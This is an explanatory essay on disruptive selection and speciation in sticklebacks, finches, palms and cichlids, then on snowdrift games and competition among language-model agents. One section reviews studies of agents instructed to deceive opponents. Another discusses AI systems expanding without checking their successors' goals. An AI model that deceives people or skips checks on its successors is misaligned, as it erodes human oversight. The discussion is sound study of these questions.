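Fish and birds reproduce sexually, unlike bacteria and Avida programs, so disruptive selection need not split their populations. Field biologists have measured disruptive selection in the wild and have looked for pairs of species that arose without a geographic barrier. The best evidence for this kind of selection and the best evidence for this kind of speciation come mostly from different organisms.

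### How common disruptive selection is

To measure selection in the wild, researchers record a trait in many individuals, along with some sign of success such as survival or growth. They then fit a curve:

w = α + βz + ½γz²

Here *w* is relative fitness, an individual's success divided by the population average, and *z* is the trait, in standard deviations from its mean. β measures directional selection. γ measures curvature, and is positive when the curve bends upwards, as under disruptive selection, and negative when it bends downwards, as under stabilizing selection. If β is zero and γ is 0.10, an individual two standard deviations from the mean has a relative fitness 0.20 higher than one at the mean.

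Statistical software reports the coefficient of z², which is half of γ, and in many papers researchers forgot to double it. A curve that climbs ever more steeply also has a positive γ, even without a dip in the middle, so researchers check that the curve's lowest point lies within the population's range of trait values.

In *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001) gathered more than 2,500 estimates of β, γ and related measures from 63 field studies of 62 species. Positive and negative values of γ were about equally common, and their typical size was only about 0.10. In *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations*, Kingsolver and Diamond (2011) again found little evidence that stabilizing selection is more common than disruptive selection.

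These results surprised biologists who had expected populations to move away from low points in fitness. But measurement error also scatters estimates evenly around zero. Bolnick and Lau (2008) note in *Predictable Patterns of Disruptive Selection in Stickleback in Postglacial Lakes* that a study may need more than 500 individuals to detect this kind of selection reliably. Many of the true values could therefore be close to zero.

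### Sticklebacks in lakes

Three-spined sticklebacks are small fish that colonized lakes in British Columbia from the sea after the last ice age. Most of these lakes contain two kinds of food, invertebrates near the shore and plankton in open water. Sticklebacks catch food using their gill rakers, a comb-like structure in the throat. Fish with few, short rakers do better on shore prey, and fish with many long ones do better on plankton. Most fish are intermediate, so they should face the most competition.

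Bolnick (2004) tested the question in the title of *Can Intraspecific Competition Drive Disruptive Selection?* directly in sticklebacks. Using body size and the relative weight of the reproductive organs as signs of fitness, he found disruptive selection on gill raker length in one of two natural populations. He then set up a pair of large enclosures in each of five lakes and moved fish from one enclosure to the other, so that one was more crowded but both kept a natural mix of fish. Disruptive selection was consistently stronger in the crowded enclosures.

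This is good evidence that competition causes the selection, because density was the main difference within each pair. The experiment did not change how common each type was, so it does not directly show an advantage for rare types. Bolnick and Lau cite a separate stickleback experiment, which Dolph Schluter published in 2003, as evidence of that advantage. A firm could run both tests on its sales agents by changing the number of agents per customer and then the mix of aims.

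Bolnick and Lau next asked how common disruptive selection is. They sampled 300 to 530 sticklebacks from each of 14 lakes on Vancouver Island. To estimate growth, they measured the ratio of RNA to DNA in muscle, which rises when a fish grows quickly.

| | Raker length | Raker number |
|---|---|---|
| Average curvature across lakes | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Lakes with significant disruptive selection | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
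| Effect of lake type | None detected | Strongest where shore and open water are balanced |
| Lakes where the sexes differ | Nearly all | 5 of 14 |

Both averages were significantly above zero, but the effect is small. In a lake with 400 fish, the standard error of each estimate was about 0.035, larger than the average effect, so detecting the trend required combining data from many lakes. The standard errors suggest that the published figures have not been doubled and that they measure growth in standard deviations. If so, a fish two standard deviations from its lake's average would typically grow only about 0.12 standard deviations faster than an average fish.

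The pattern across lakes partly fits the theory. Disruptive selection on raker number was strongest in lakes of about 40 to 50 hectares. Small lakes are mostly shore habitat and large ones are mostly open water, so fish in both have less opportunity to specialise on different foods. The balance between the two habitats accounted for 60 percent of the variation among lakes. This is a correlation, and predators or genetic variation might also differ with lake size.

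None of the 14 populations had split. The distribution of traits in each still had a single peak, and genetic markers showed no sign of separate breeding groups. Bolnick and Lau suggest that the fish may not prefer similar mates strongly enough, perhaps because choosiness reduces fitness. Another possibility they raise is that the sexes have divided up the food. Males have longer rakers than females in nearly every lake, and disruptive selection on raker length was weaker where this difference was larger (a correlation of −0.55). If males and females eat different prey, competition eases without any barrier to interbreeding.

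A few lakes contain two kinds of stickleback that rarely interbreed, one feeding on the bottom and the other on plankton. *Adaptive divergence and the evolution of hybrid trait mismatch in threespine stickleback* counts three such lakes, down from five. Rueffler and colleagues find more support for the two kinds having begun as separate populations than for one population having split under the selection that Bolnick measured. On their account, sea fish colonized each lake twice as sea levels changed. The first arrivals had evolved an intermediate diet, and competition with the second wave then pushed them towards feeding on the bottom, which widened the existing difference.

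The lost pairs also show that a split can reverse. Eric Taylor and colleagues reported in 2006 that interbreeding had largely merged the Enos Lake pair into one variable population.

In 2025, *Non-random mating behaviour between diverging littoral and pelagic three-spined sticklebacks* reported that shore and open-water fish do not mate at random in Upper Lake Constance, where the species is a recent invader. Interbreeding would therefore counteract selection less there than in the Vancouver Island lakes, though non-random mating is still far from complete separation.

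### Finches with two beak sizes

The medium ground finches at El Garrapatero, on the Galápagos island of Santa Cruz, are closer to a visible split. Many have small beaks and many have large ones, but fewer have beaks in between. Andrew Hendry, Jeffrey Podos and colleagues caught, measured and banded hundreds of them in 2004, then looked for the same birds over the next two years. *New Research on Darwin's Finches Offers Rare Glimpse Into How Species Diverge* (2008) reports that birds with intermediate beaks disappeared more often than those with small or large beaks. Food was scarce because of a severe drought.

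Beausoleil, Frishkoff and colleagues (2019), in *Temporally varying disruptive selection in the medium ground finch (Geospiza fortis)*, extended this work to 1,073 birds caught between 2003 and 2011. They plotted survival against beak size, found two peaks in each interval, and estimated γ using only the birds between those peaks. They left out 2007–2008 because there were too few intermediate birds.

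| Interval | Birds between the peaks | Birds seen again | γ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 70 | 20 | 0.87 | yes |
| 2005–2006 | 111 | 23 | 0.68 | yes |
| 2006–2007 | 185 | 13 | 0.27 | no |
| 2008–2009 | 55 | 11 | 0.46 | no |
| 2009–2010 | 134 | 20 | 1.04 | yes |
| 2010–2011 | 98 | 14 | 0.42 | no |

These values are far larger than those for sticklebacks, but the two aren't comparable because the finch values describe survival across part of the population, while the stickleback values describe growth across all of it. The finch values are probably also too high, because Beausoleil and colleagues used the same survival data to locate the peaks and to calculate γ, and a curve between two peaks has to dip. Researchers also counted any bird they never caught again as dead, though some may have moved away or avoided the nets.

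Despite these reservations, selection against birds with intermediate beaks could be severe in some years. In 2009–2010, estimated survival at the bottom of the dip was 10 percent lower than at the small-beaked peak and 50 percent lower than at the large-beaked peak. In 2006–2007, it was only about 4 and 11 percent lower.

The evidence that competition caused this selection is weaker than for sticklebacks, because nobody changed the number of finches or the mix of beak sizes. Intermediate birds could do badly simply because few seeds suit them. The weather evidence is ambiguous. The earlier study linked disruptive selection to drought, but Beausoleil and colleagues found it strongest when the previous year's dry season had been relatively wet. They suggest that wet conditions let more young birds survive, which increases competition a year later. This result rests on six intervals, was only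 just significant (p = 0.048), and was the only significant one among four rainfall comparisons.

Beak size also affects the finches' song and choice of mates, which can reduce interbreeding between the two groups. *Divergence with gene flow as facilitated by ecological difference* (2010) found that differences in beak size influence gene flow within the species on a single island. But Beausoleil and colleagues saw no sign that the two groups were becoming separate species. They suspect that the groups mix again during years of weak selection.

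It is also unclear whether the two groups arose by splitting. In *The fitness landscape of a community of Darwin's finches* (2023), Beausoleil, Carrión and colleagues think that interbreeding with the large ground finch probably contributed to them. Large-beaked medium ground finches at the site grade continuously into that species. If its genes supplied the large beaks, disruptive selection may be maintaining a difference that interbreeding produced.

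That difference can disappear when the food changes. *Possible human impacts on adaptive radiation* compared El Garrapatero with Academy Bay, about 10 kilometres away. Finches at Academy Bay also once had two common beak sizes, but they lost this pattern as the human population grew. People there have changed what the finches eat, which may have removed the disadvantage of an intermediate beak. Migration between the sites probably does not explain the loss, because Beausoleil and colleagues recorded only one move among 8,417 birds. Similarly, two groups of sales agents might merge if a new product suited both the customers who had wanted a quick deal and those who had wanted a long relationship.

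### Criteria for a split without separation

A measurement of selection covers a few years, while speciation usually takes far longer, so biologists have to reconstruct past splits from living species. Jerry Coyne and H. Allen Orr, in their 2004 book *Speciation*, proposed four conditions for accepting that a split happened without geographic separation:

- The species now live in largely or completely overlapping areas.
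- Strong barriers, preferably genetic ones, keep them from interbreeding.
- They are each other's closest relatives, or a group descended from one ancestor that no outside species shares.
- Their history and geography make a past period of separation very unlikely.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The stickleback pairs fail it if two invasions produced them. Candidates therefore tend to come from small, isolated places, such as oceanic islands and crater lakes. The accepted cases are a poor guide to how often such splits happen, because a population that split in the middle of a continent would rarely leave enough evidence to qualify.

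A pair of species could meet all four conditions without competition for food, or even disruptive selection on an ecological trait, because none of the conditions concerns what caused the split. For example, chromosome doubling can separate a new plant species from its parents in a single generation.

### Palms and apple maggots

Two species of *Howea* palm on Lord Howe Island are among the strongest candidates for speciation without geographic isolation. The island is nearly 600 kilometres from Australia and covers about 15 square kilometres, and wind carries the palms' pollen across it. Vincent Savolainen and colleagues reported in 2006 that the species are each other's closest relatives and diverged long after the island formed. One grows mainly on chalky lowland soils and the other on volcanic soils. Their flowering peaks are several weeks apart, so relatively little pollen passes between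 them.

Critics replied that the island was once much larger, so the palms might have lived apart. In 2019, Alexander Papadopulos and colleagues addressed this by comparing how well different histories fit the palms' DNA, and found support for a split despite high gene flow.

The palms are better evidence that speciation happened than that it happened by the process in the bird model. They resemble the model with separate patches, because each soil favours a different type regardless of which type is common. If the soil itself shifts flowering time, a plant that colonizes the other soil becomes partly isolated at once, before a preference for similar mates has evolved.

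The apple maggot fly, *Rhagoletis pomonella*, is splitting into two groups that feed on different fruit. The split began in the mid-1800s, when some populations moved from hawthorn fruit, where the species originally laid its eggs, to apples, a crop that settlers had brought to North America. Apples ripen several weeks before hawthorns, and an adult fly lives for only about a month, so a fly that emerges at the right time for one fruit is poorly timed for the other. The flies also mate on their host fruit, which separates the two groups further.

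Jeffrey Feder and colleagues estimated in the 1990s that roughly 4 to 6 percent of flies still moved between the hosts each generation. Selection on timing is strong enough to maintain the differences despite this exchange. But the flies are races of one species, so they don't yet meet Coyne and Orr's condition about barriers to interbreeding.

Feder and colleagues found in 2003 that some of the genetic variation behind the flies' difference in timing originated in Mexico, in populations that became isolated from the northern flies more than a million years ago. The move to apples happened within shared territory, but selection acted on variants that geographic separation had helped to create. The opportunity to move also came from a new crop rather than from crowding on an existing one.

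### Cichlids in crater lakes

Volcanic crater lakes often have no river through which fish can easily enter, so related species found only in one such lake may have split without a physical barrier between them. Barombi Mbo, a crater lake in Cameroon only about two kilometres across, contains 11 species of cichlid. In 1994, Ulrich Schliewen and colleagues found that the cichlids' mitochondrial DNA, which fish inherit only from their mothers, suggested that the species descended from a single ancestor within the lake.

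Younger lakes show earlier stages. *Rapid sympatric ecological differentiation of crater lake cichlid fishes within historic times* examined fish in Lake Apoyeque in Nicaragua, which cichlids appear to have colonized only about a century ago. Some have thick lips and others thin ones. Lip size, body shape, throat-jaw shape and diet each fitted two overlapping bell curves better than one. The results for chemical traces of long-term diet were less clear.

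Disruptive selection could produce two peaks in a trait's distribution, but so could a single gene with a large effect or a difference in what young fish eat. Two peaks are therefore not enough to show disruptive selection. The two lip types of cichlid showed almost no difference in the genetic markers that the study examined, so they had not become separate species. Sticklebacks have only one peak, even though disruptive selection on them is measurable.

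Researchers have since used whole genomes to test the claim that each lake's species descend from a single colonization. Mitochondrial DNA is inherited as one unit and traces only one line of ancestry, so it can miss later arrivals whose genes survive elsewhere in the genome. To detect these arrivals, researchers compare two lake species with a related species from a nearby river. If both lake species descend from a single colonization and never interbred with river fish again, the river fish should match each of them about equally often at the places where the two lake species' DNA differs. A clear excess of matches with one lake species suggests later interbreeding.

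Christopher Martin and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Cameroon's crater-lake cichlids in 2015 and found that river fish had contributed genes to the lake populations after the first colonization, including in Barombi Mbo. Andreas Kautt and colleagues reported in 2016 that fish in two Nicaraguan lakes, Apoyo and Xiloá, had also later received more genes from the large lakes their ancestors came from.

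These findings weaken the case because the later colonists had evolved outside the crater. They could have brought differences in diet or mate choice that evolved while the populations were separated. If so, geographic separation helped produce the lake species, as it may have helped produce the stickleback pairs. At the extreme, one lake species might descend mainly from the first colonists and another mainly from the second.

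But if newcomers first merged with the residents into one interbreeding population that later divided, the split still happened inside the lake. The newcomers would have supplied extra variation, but not a ready-made second species. Kautt and colleagues found that the species in Apoyo and Xiloá formed after the mixing. In Barombi Mbo, Emilie Richards and colleagues reported in 2018 that only small parts of the genome had entered some species and not others. They could not establish whether those parts had helped cause the split.

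In 2020, Kautt and colleagues compared more than 450 genomes of the Nicaraguan fish and found that conspicuous differences with a simple genetic basis, such as thick lips or gold colouring, did not coincide with divergence across the genome. The fish with the most widespread divergence differed in traits that many genes influence, such as body shape. In the simulations of sexual populations, by contrast, more genes usually made a split harder. One possible reason for the difference is that selection on many genes at once opposes gene flow across much of the genome, while selection on a single gene opposes it only in nearby DNA.

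## Cooperators and defectors arising from one population

How much an individual contributes to a shared benefit is closer to a goal than bill size or gill rakers, which affect what an animal eats. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004) modelled the evolution of this trait in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*. In their model, a population whose members all contribute the same amount often splits into one group that contributes heavily and another that contributes very little.

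The model extends the snowdrift game, in which a snowdrift traps two drivers. If either driver shovels, both get home, so each would rather leave the work to the other. But a driver whose partner refuses does better to shovel alone than to stay stuck. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the benefits of cooperating go only to the partner, so each player always does better by refusing.

EvoLudo, a set of online simulations by Christoph Hauert, uses yeast as an example. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that turns the sugar around them into food, which any nearby cell can absorb. Cells that make little enzyme use fewer resources and reproduce faster, but if no cell makes any, they all starve.

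### How a uniform population splits

In the continuous version, each individual contributes an amount *x* between 0 and 1. When it meets an individual that contributes *y*, its payoff is

B(x + y) − C(x)

B is the benefit from the two contributions together, and C is the cost of the individual's own contribution (not the competition function here). Individuals meet at random, and those with higher payoffs leave more copies.

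If all residents contribute *x*, each earns B(2x) − C(x). A rare mutant that contributes *y* meets only residents and earns B(x + y) − C(y). The difference is its invasion fitness:

s(y, x) = B(x + y) − C(y) − [B(2x) − C(x)]

The slope and curvature of this function answer the same questions as in the bird model:

- **Where evolution can rest.** The slope at y = x is B′(2x) − C′(x). Contributions rise as long as a little more effort brings the contributor more than it costs, and they stop changing at a value x* where B′(2x*) = C′(x*).
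- **Whether evolution leads there.** The slope must change from positive to negative as *x* passes x*, which requires 2B″(2x*) − C″(x*) < 0. The 2 appears because both individuals in a meeting of residents change their contribution.
- **Whether the population then splits.** Mutants on both sides can invade if the curvature is positive when only the mutant's contribution changes, which requires B″(2x*) − C″(x*) > 0.

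The last two conditions hold together only if 2B″ < C″ < B″ < 0. Each extra unit of effort must therefore add less shared benefit and less cost than the one before. When two individuals both contribute moderately, each bears the high cost of the first units of effort, whereas with one large contributor that cost arises only once.

Hauert's review *Evolutionary Dynamics* gives an example with B(z) = 6z − 1.4z² and C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x². The resting point is where 6 − 5.6x = 4.56 − 3.2x, so x* = 0.6. Since B″ = −2.8 and C″ = −3.2, the convergence test gives 2B″ − C″ = −2.4, which is negative, so the population evolves toward 0.6. The branching test gives B″ − C″ = +0.4, which is positive, so the population splits there.

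When all individuals contribute 0.6, each earns 3.024. A mutant that contributes nothing earns 3.096, and one that contributes 1 earns 3.056. But a mutant that contributes 0.7 earns only 0.002 more than the others, so chance can easily undo the first small steps toward a split in a small population, as it can in small bird populations.

With quadratic functions like these, the two groups move apart until one contributes 1 and the other 0. A full contributor then earns 3.44 when it meets another full contributor and 1.64 when it meets a non-contributor. A non-contributor earns 4.60 from a full contributor and nothing from another non-contributor. If *p* is the share of full contributors, the two types earn the same when

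3.44p + 1.64(1 − p) = 4.60p

which gives p = 1.64/2.80, or about 59 percent.

This pair lasts, unlike the two bird types at ±0.44, because an individual contributing 0.5 would earn 0.05 less than either type and contributions can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. A limit on the trait isn't always necessary. In one of EvoLudo's examples with other cost and benefit functions, the upper group stops at a moderate contribution without reaching a limit.

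The split makes everyone worse off. The average payoff falls from 3.02 to 2.69, although everyone could earn 3.46 if each contributed 0.93. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback named this the "Tragedy of the Commune", and Hauert notes that such unequal contributions could cause serious conflict among people who expect fairness.

The imaginary sales firm could face the same situation if all its agents rely on the firm's reputation. Agents could spend effort on keeping customers happy, or leave that to others and push for sales. The population would split into these two types only if extra reputation brought diminishing returns and looking after each customer took less effort with practice or scale.

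### Types that merge

Two types that coexist in the all-or-nothing game can still disappear once partial contributions are possible. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki and Okada, 2015) starts with populations that already contain full contributors and non-contributors. When B and C are quadratic, the sign of B″ − C″ also determines whether these two types persist. They stay apart if it is positive, but move towards each other and merge at x* if it is negative.

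In one of Sasaki and Okada's simulations, the benefit from a pair's total contribution z is B(z) = 7z − 1.7z², and the cost of a player's own contribution x is C(x) = 4.6x − x². Full contributors and non-contributors can coexist in equal numbers if no other type exists. But B″ − C″ is negative (−1.4), and when a population of 10,000 started as this mixture, it merged into a single type contributing about 0.5. Merging raised the average payoff from 2.65 to 3.25, though they found other settings in which it lowers the payoff.

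They found that merging occurs under a wider range of conditions than a lasting split. It always occurs if each extra unit of effort carries a larger penalty than the last and the resting point lies between 0 and 1. Stable coexistence between two AI agents with opposite goals is therefore weak evidence that their descendants would remain distinct, unless intermediate goals are impossible or do badly.

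The outcome also depends on whether individuals inherit an amount to contribute or a probability of contributing. Suppose each individual contributes all or nothing, and inherits only the probability. Sasaki and Okada point out that at the resting point every probability then does equally well, so rare variants spread or disappear by chance. The population could consist of one type that always contributes and another that never does, or of a single type that mixes both behaviours, and selection would not favour either arrangement.

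### Games in which the common type wins

Many games give rare types no advantage. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) found that when costs and benefits are linear, contributions evolve to the maximum or the minimum, depending on the ratio of benefit to cost, rather than settling in between. In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, where an individual's contribution benefits only its partner, contributions fall to zero.

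In a stag hunt, whichever type is already common has the advantage. Suppose two hunters who cooperate catch a stag and earn 4 each, a hunter who tries for a stag alone earns 0, and a hunter who goes after hares always earns 2. If *p* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns 4*p* on average, which is more than the hare hunter's 2 only when cooperators are in the majority. The table compares this with the snowdrift example above.

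| Share of cooperators | Snowdrift: cooperator | Snowdrift: non-contributor | Stag hunt: cooperator | Stag hunt: hare hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.66 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 2.36 | 1.84 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 59% | 2.70 | 2.71 | 2.36 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 3.42 | 4.55 | 3.96 | 2.00 |

In the snowdrift game, the rarer type gains until the shares reach about 59 and 41 percent. In the stag hunt, any small disturbance moves an evenly split population to all one type or all the other. Chassang's farming agents are in a similar position when they refuse to trade with less strict agents.

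The size of inherited changes can also determine whether a game produces one type or two. In another of Hauert's examples, B(z) = 3.4z − 0.5z² and C(x) = 4x − 1.5x². If evolution proceeds by small steps, a population that starts below a contribution level of 0.6 ends with no contributions, and one that starts above it ends with full contributions. But if one large change produces a full contributor among non-contributors, it earns 0.4 while they earn nothing, so its type spreads to 40 percent of the population. A firm that adjusted its agents' instructions slightly each week might therefore end up with one type, while a firm that rewrote them completely might end up with two.

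### Language-model agents with different goals

Two studies gave language-model agents different aims and worked out which ones selection would favour. Both started with several types already present, so they tested whether the types coexist but not whether a single population would split.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave copies of one model, Kimi K2, three different sets of instructions. They told all the agents to maximise their own payoff. They also told cooperative agents to avoid deceiving or exploiting opponents, and deceptive agents to mislead opponents where this helped. Plain maximisers received no further guidance.

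Each agent wrote a program that chose its moves for ten rounds and could read the opponent's program. After each match, the agents saw the results and each other's code, then wrote new programs for the next one, for up to ten matches. The agents' aims affected the programs they wrote. According to another language model acting as a judge, deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often.

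The agents played two games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player gains a point for a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoff of each type against each other type into the replicator equation. In this equation, a type's share of the population grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. The results differed between the games:

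- In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over from every starting mixture, and the cooperative and deceptive types both disappeared.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture.

Neither game had a stable mixture of goals. The prisoner's dilemma result resembles a stag hunt more than a snowdrift game, probably because agents in repeated play can reward cooperation and punish exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that simple reciprocal programs helped the cooperative type. But the calculation allowed only three fixed types, so an agent with an intermediate goal could not appear and change the result.

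Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated a larger population of 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user also chose an attitude, Collective or Selfish. The models had written 9,216 strategies in advance, first in words and then as code, and each assistant drew its strategy from those for its model and its user's attitude.

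The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, players' contributions doubled in value and the group shared the total equally. In the collective risk game, every player received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, players harvested a resource that shrank if too many of them took large amounts.

After each set of games, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user's payoff was higher. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations. Welfare in the table runs from 0 for the worst possible total payoff to 100 for the best.

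| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

The Selfish attitude dominated in groups of 64, and welfare collapsed. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective assistants, and these groups earn so much that other users copy them. The incentives also differ, because a player in the public goods game gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64.

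Both attitudes survived in groups of four, and most runs of the public goods and common pool games probably contained both. The published standard errors are only 1 or 2 percentage points. If every run had ended with all users Collective or all users Selfish, an average of 40 percent would have a standard error of about 5 points. The mixture still may not be a stable polymorphism.

Mutation could explain why both attitudes persisted, without any advantage for rare types. Each user's attitude had a 0.25 percent chance of being randomly replaced in every generation. In a population of 512, this would keep both attitudes present, in equal shares on average, even if they earned the same. Selection was also mild, since a user who met someone better off by a tenth of the possible range copied them only about 52 percent of the time. To test whether each attitude has an advantage when rare, researchers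 would have to turn off mutation and introduce each one at a low frequency, as Chow did with the programs in Avida.

The payoffs give little reason to expect such protection in at least two of the games. In a single all-or-nothing round of the public goods game, a player always gives up more by contributing than the contribution returns to them. In such a round of the collective risk game with groups of four, a player gives up 1 to contribute and gains 2 from doing so only if exactly one of the other three contributes. In randomly formed groups this happens at most 44 percent of the time, so the expected return is at most 0.89. In a snowdrift game, by contrast, a lone contributor benefits from contributing. Repeated rounds complicate the comparison, because the strategies could respond to what others had done.

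### When selection acts on a goal

Selection can change how common a goal is directly, indirectly or not at all.

Selection acts directly when the goal changes behaviour that affects how many copies an agent leaves. In groups of 64, for example, the Selfish attitude led assistants to contribute less and earn more than their rivals. But the same words can have different effects in different models. Willis and colleagues tested the strategies against every possible history of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. In the public goods game, Collective strategies cooperated in 68 percent of cases when Claude wrote them and in 39 percent when Gemini did. Two users with the same stated goal could therefore face different selection.

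A goal can also spread because agents inherit it together with a trait that gets them copied more often. Suppose one of the firm's thousand agents is patient and also has a new instruction that makes it answer customers faster. If speed lets its lineage grow 5 percent faster each week and patience makes no difference, half the agents will be patient after about 140 weeks, unless chance eliminates the lineage early. Biologists call this hitchhiking. It is especially strong among clones, because no recombination separates the two traits.

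In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users copied a model and an attitude together, which linked the two. In the collective risk game with groups of 64, 80 percent of users ended up with GPT and the Selfish attitude. Some of the Selfish attitude's success may have come from being paired with GPT.

Linkage could also split a population by goal even when competition has nothing to do with goals. If agents branched into fast, cheap ones and slow, thorough ones, and the two founding lineages happened to differ in honesty, the population would divide by honesty as well. Chance would determine which type was more honest. This is an inference from how clones inherit traits, and neither study tested it.

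If a goal neither affects how many copies an agent leaves nor is inherited with a trait that does, its share of the population drifts, changing only by chance. If two such goals started at equal shares among 1,000 agents, chance would take about 700 complete turnovers of the population, on average, to eliminate one. The goals may have been nearly neutral in the common pool game with groups of four. Gemini users made up 84 percent of the population there, split almost equally between Collective (43 percent of the population) and Selfish (41 percent). Gemini's assistants achieved good welfare in groups of that size whatever the mix of attitudes.

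Whether a goal is neutral depends on the situation. Valuing loyal customers might not affect an agent's earnings until the agent meets a customer it could profit from cheating.

### Whether competition erodes values

People who expect many AI systems to compete with one another disagree about what would happen to the systems' values. On the pessimistic view, an agent that devotes resources to kindness or human welfare has fewer left for growth, so a rival without those values will outgrow it. This could happen fast because AI systems can copy themselves quickly, and eventually all the survivors would pursue little except their own expansion.

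Optimists reply that intense competition in nature has produced enormous variety. Many species of plankton coexist in water that looks uniform. An organism with limited energy can't excel at everything, and a species that becomes common creates opportunities for others to exploit it. Competition may even have produced human values such as fairness and loyalty, because groups that cooperate and punish cheats tend to beat groups that don't. AI systems might develop similar values if they met repeatedly, remembered one another, could gain from trade and had roughly equal power. The argument fails if one system becomes stronger than all the others combined.

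A different argument is that competition will stop affecting values. A far-sighted agent with almost any goal would see that it needs resources first, so it could behave exactly like a ruthless competitor and pursue its goal later. Selection would then neither favor nor disfavor that goal.

That works only if the agent can ensure that its successors share its goal. An exact copy is easy to make, but a better successor may need a new design, and checking that design's goals takes time and resources. An agent that does not care what its successors value can skip the checks and expand faster. Selection would then favour indifference about successors' goals, even if it did not favour any particular goal. The strength of this pressure would depend on how much time and resources checking takes, which better methods for inspecting AI systems could reduce.

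The pessimistic view describes some of these games well, including the Coin Game and the groups of 64. It does not hold in general, because cooperative agents could resist the other types in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and selection in the snowdrift game protects contributors when they are rare. But the optimistic reply shows only that competition can preserve variety, and a varied population may not include the values people hope to keep. Even when contributors survive, as in the snowdrift game, everyone can end up with less than before the split.

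## AI tools competing for the same audience

Two advertising agencies that ask the same chatbot for a slogan may get nearly identical ones, which makes each slogan worth less. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models how producers respond when an output loses value as more of them make it. Rare outputs then have an advantage, as rare bill sizes do in the bird model. But unlike birds, which inherit their bills, producers choose what to make, so outputs can become more varied without any population splitting.

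### Sharing the value of an output

In Raghavan's model, each producer uses an AI tool to make one output from a very large set of possible ones. A producer who alone makes output *k* earns its full value, d_k. If C_k producers make it, each earns

d_k / s(C_k)

where *s* grows with the number of producers. Raghavan mostly uses s(C) = C^γ, in which γ sets how much crowding hurts. If γ = 0, crowding makes no difference. If γ = 1, the producers share the value equally. If γ is infinite, an output is worth nothing unless only one producer makes it. That is the scoring rule in Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer.

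Raghavan also assumes that for any given request, a tool ranks the possible outputs from most to least likely. Users can even out the probabilities by rewording the prompt or raising the temperature, a setting that makes the tool's choices more random, but they cannot change the ranking.

Suppose two producers share one tool, and only two outputs have any value, the first worth 3 and the second worth 2. A lone producer would always make the first. If both made it, they would split its value equally and earn 1.5 each. Let *p* be the probability that each producer makes the first output. The first output then brings an average of 3(1 − p/2), because a rival takes half its value with probability *p*. The second brings 2(1 − (1 − p)/2). Neither producer can gain by changing *p* when these two averages are equal, which gives p = 0.8 and average earnings of 1.80.

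If both chose p = 0.6 instead, they would earn 1.90 each. But the first output would then bring 2.1 and the second only 1.6, so each producer would be tempted to make the first more often. The same formulas give these results for larger numbers of producers:

| Producers | Probability of the first output at equilibrium | Probability that gives the highest total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
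| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% |
| 5 | 62% | 53% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% |

Raghavan proves that this pattern holds generally. Adding producers or raising γ never makes the equilibrium less diverse and usually makes it more diverse. The equilibrium is never more diverse than the socially best mixture, but it achieves at least half of the highest possible total value.

All of this depends on an output being worth less when others produce it too. One of Raghavan's examples is teachers who use AI to write homework problems. A teacher loses nothing if a colleague elsewhere sets the same problem, so their problems can stay alike. But if some teachers publish solutions online, a problem that others also use becomes less useful, and teachers have a reason to vary theirs.

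### Tools that do better in a crowd

Producers who can choose between tools have another way to avoid competing with each other. In the example, if a second tool ranked the two outputs in the opposite order, one producer could make only the first output and the other only the second. They would earn 3 and 2, a total of 5, compared with 3.8 if both used the best shared mixture.

Most producers in a crowded market can therefore end up using a tool that would be worse for a lone producer. A version of Raghavan's proof uses three valuable outputs, worth 1, 0.9 and 0.9, among a huge number of worthless ones. Tool A ranks the best output first but puts the other two at the end. Tool B ranks the two slightly less valuable outputs first and the best one last. A lone producer chooses A and earns 1. Now suppose there are three producers, and those who pick the same output split its value equally. One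 uses A and earns 1, while the other two use B, pick at random between its two good outputs and earn an average of 0.675 each. If either switched to A, it would earn only 0.5.

Some tools attract no producers, such as one that copies a rival's ranking but puts a worthless output at the top. A tool that ranks every output in exact order of value can keep all the producers, whatever other tools exist. If there are enough producers, any less accurate tool can lose some of them to a suitable rival.

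### Scattergories and app icons

Raghavan tested these predictions with six small language models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Mistral, Nemotron Mini and Phi-3.5. Each model was sampled 2,000 times at each of many temperatures for each of 25 combinations of a letter and a category, such as fish beginning with B. A seventh model, Qwen 2.5, judged whether the answers were valid. Raghavan then used the samples to calculate which temperature players would choose in games with up to 15 players. In the main results, players who gave the same answer shared the point, because under the game's usual rule the equilibrium and the socially best choice are the same in theory.

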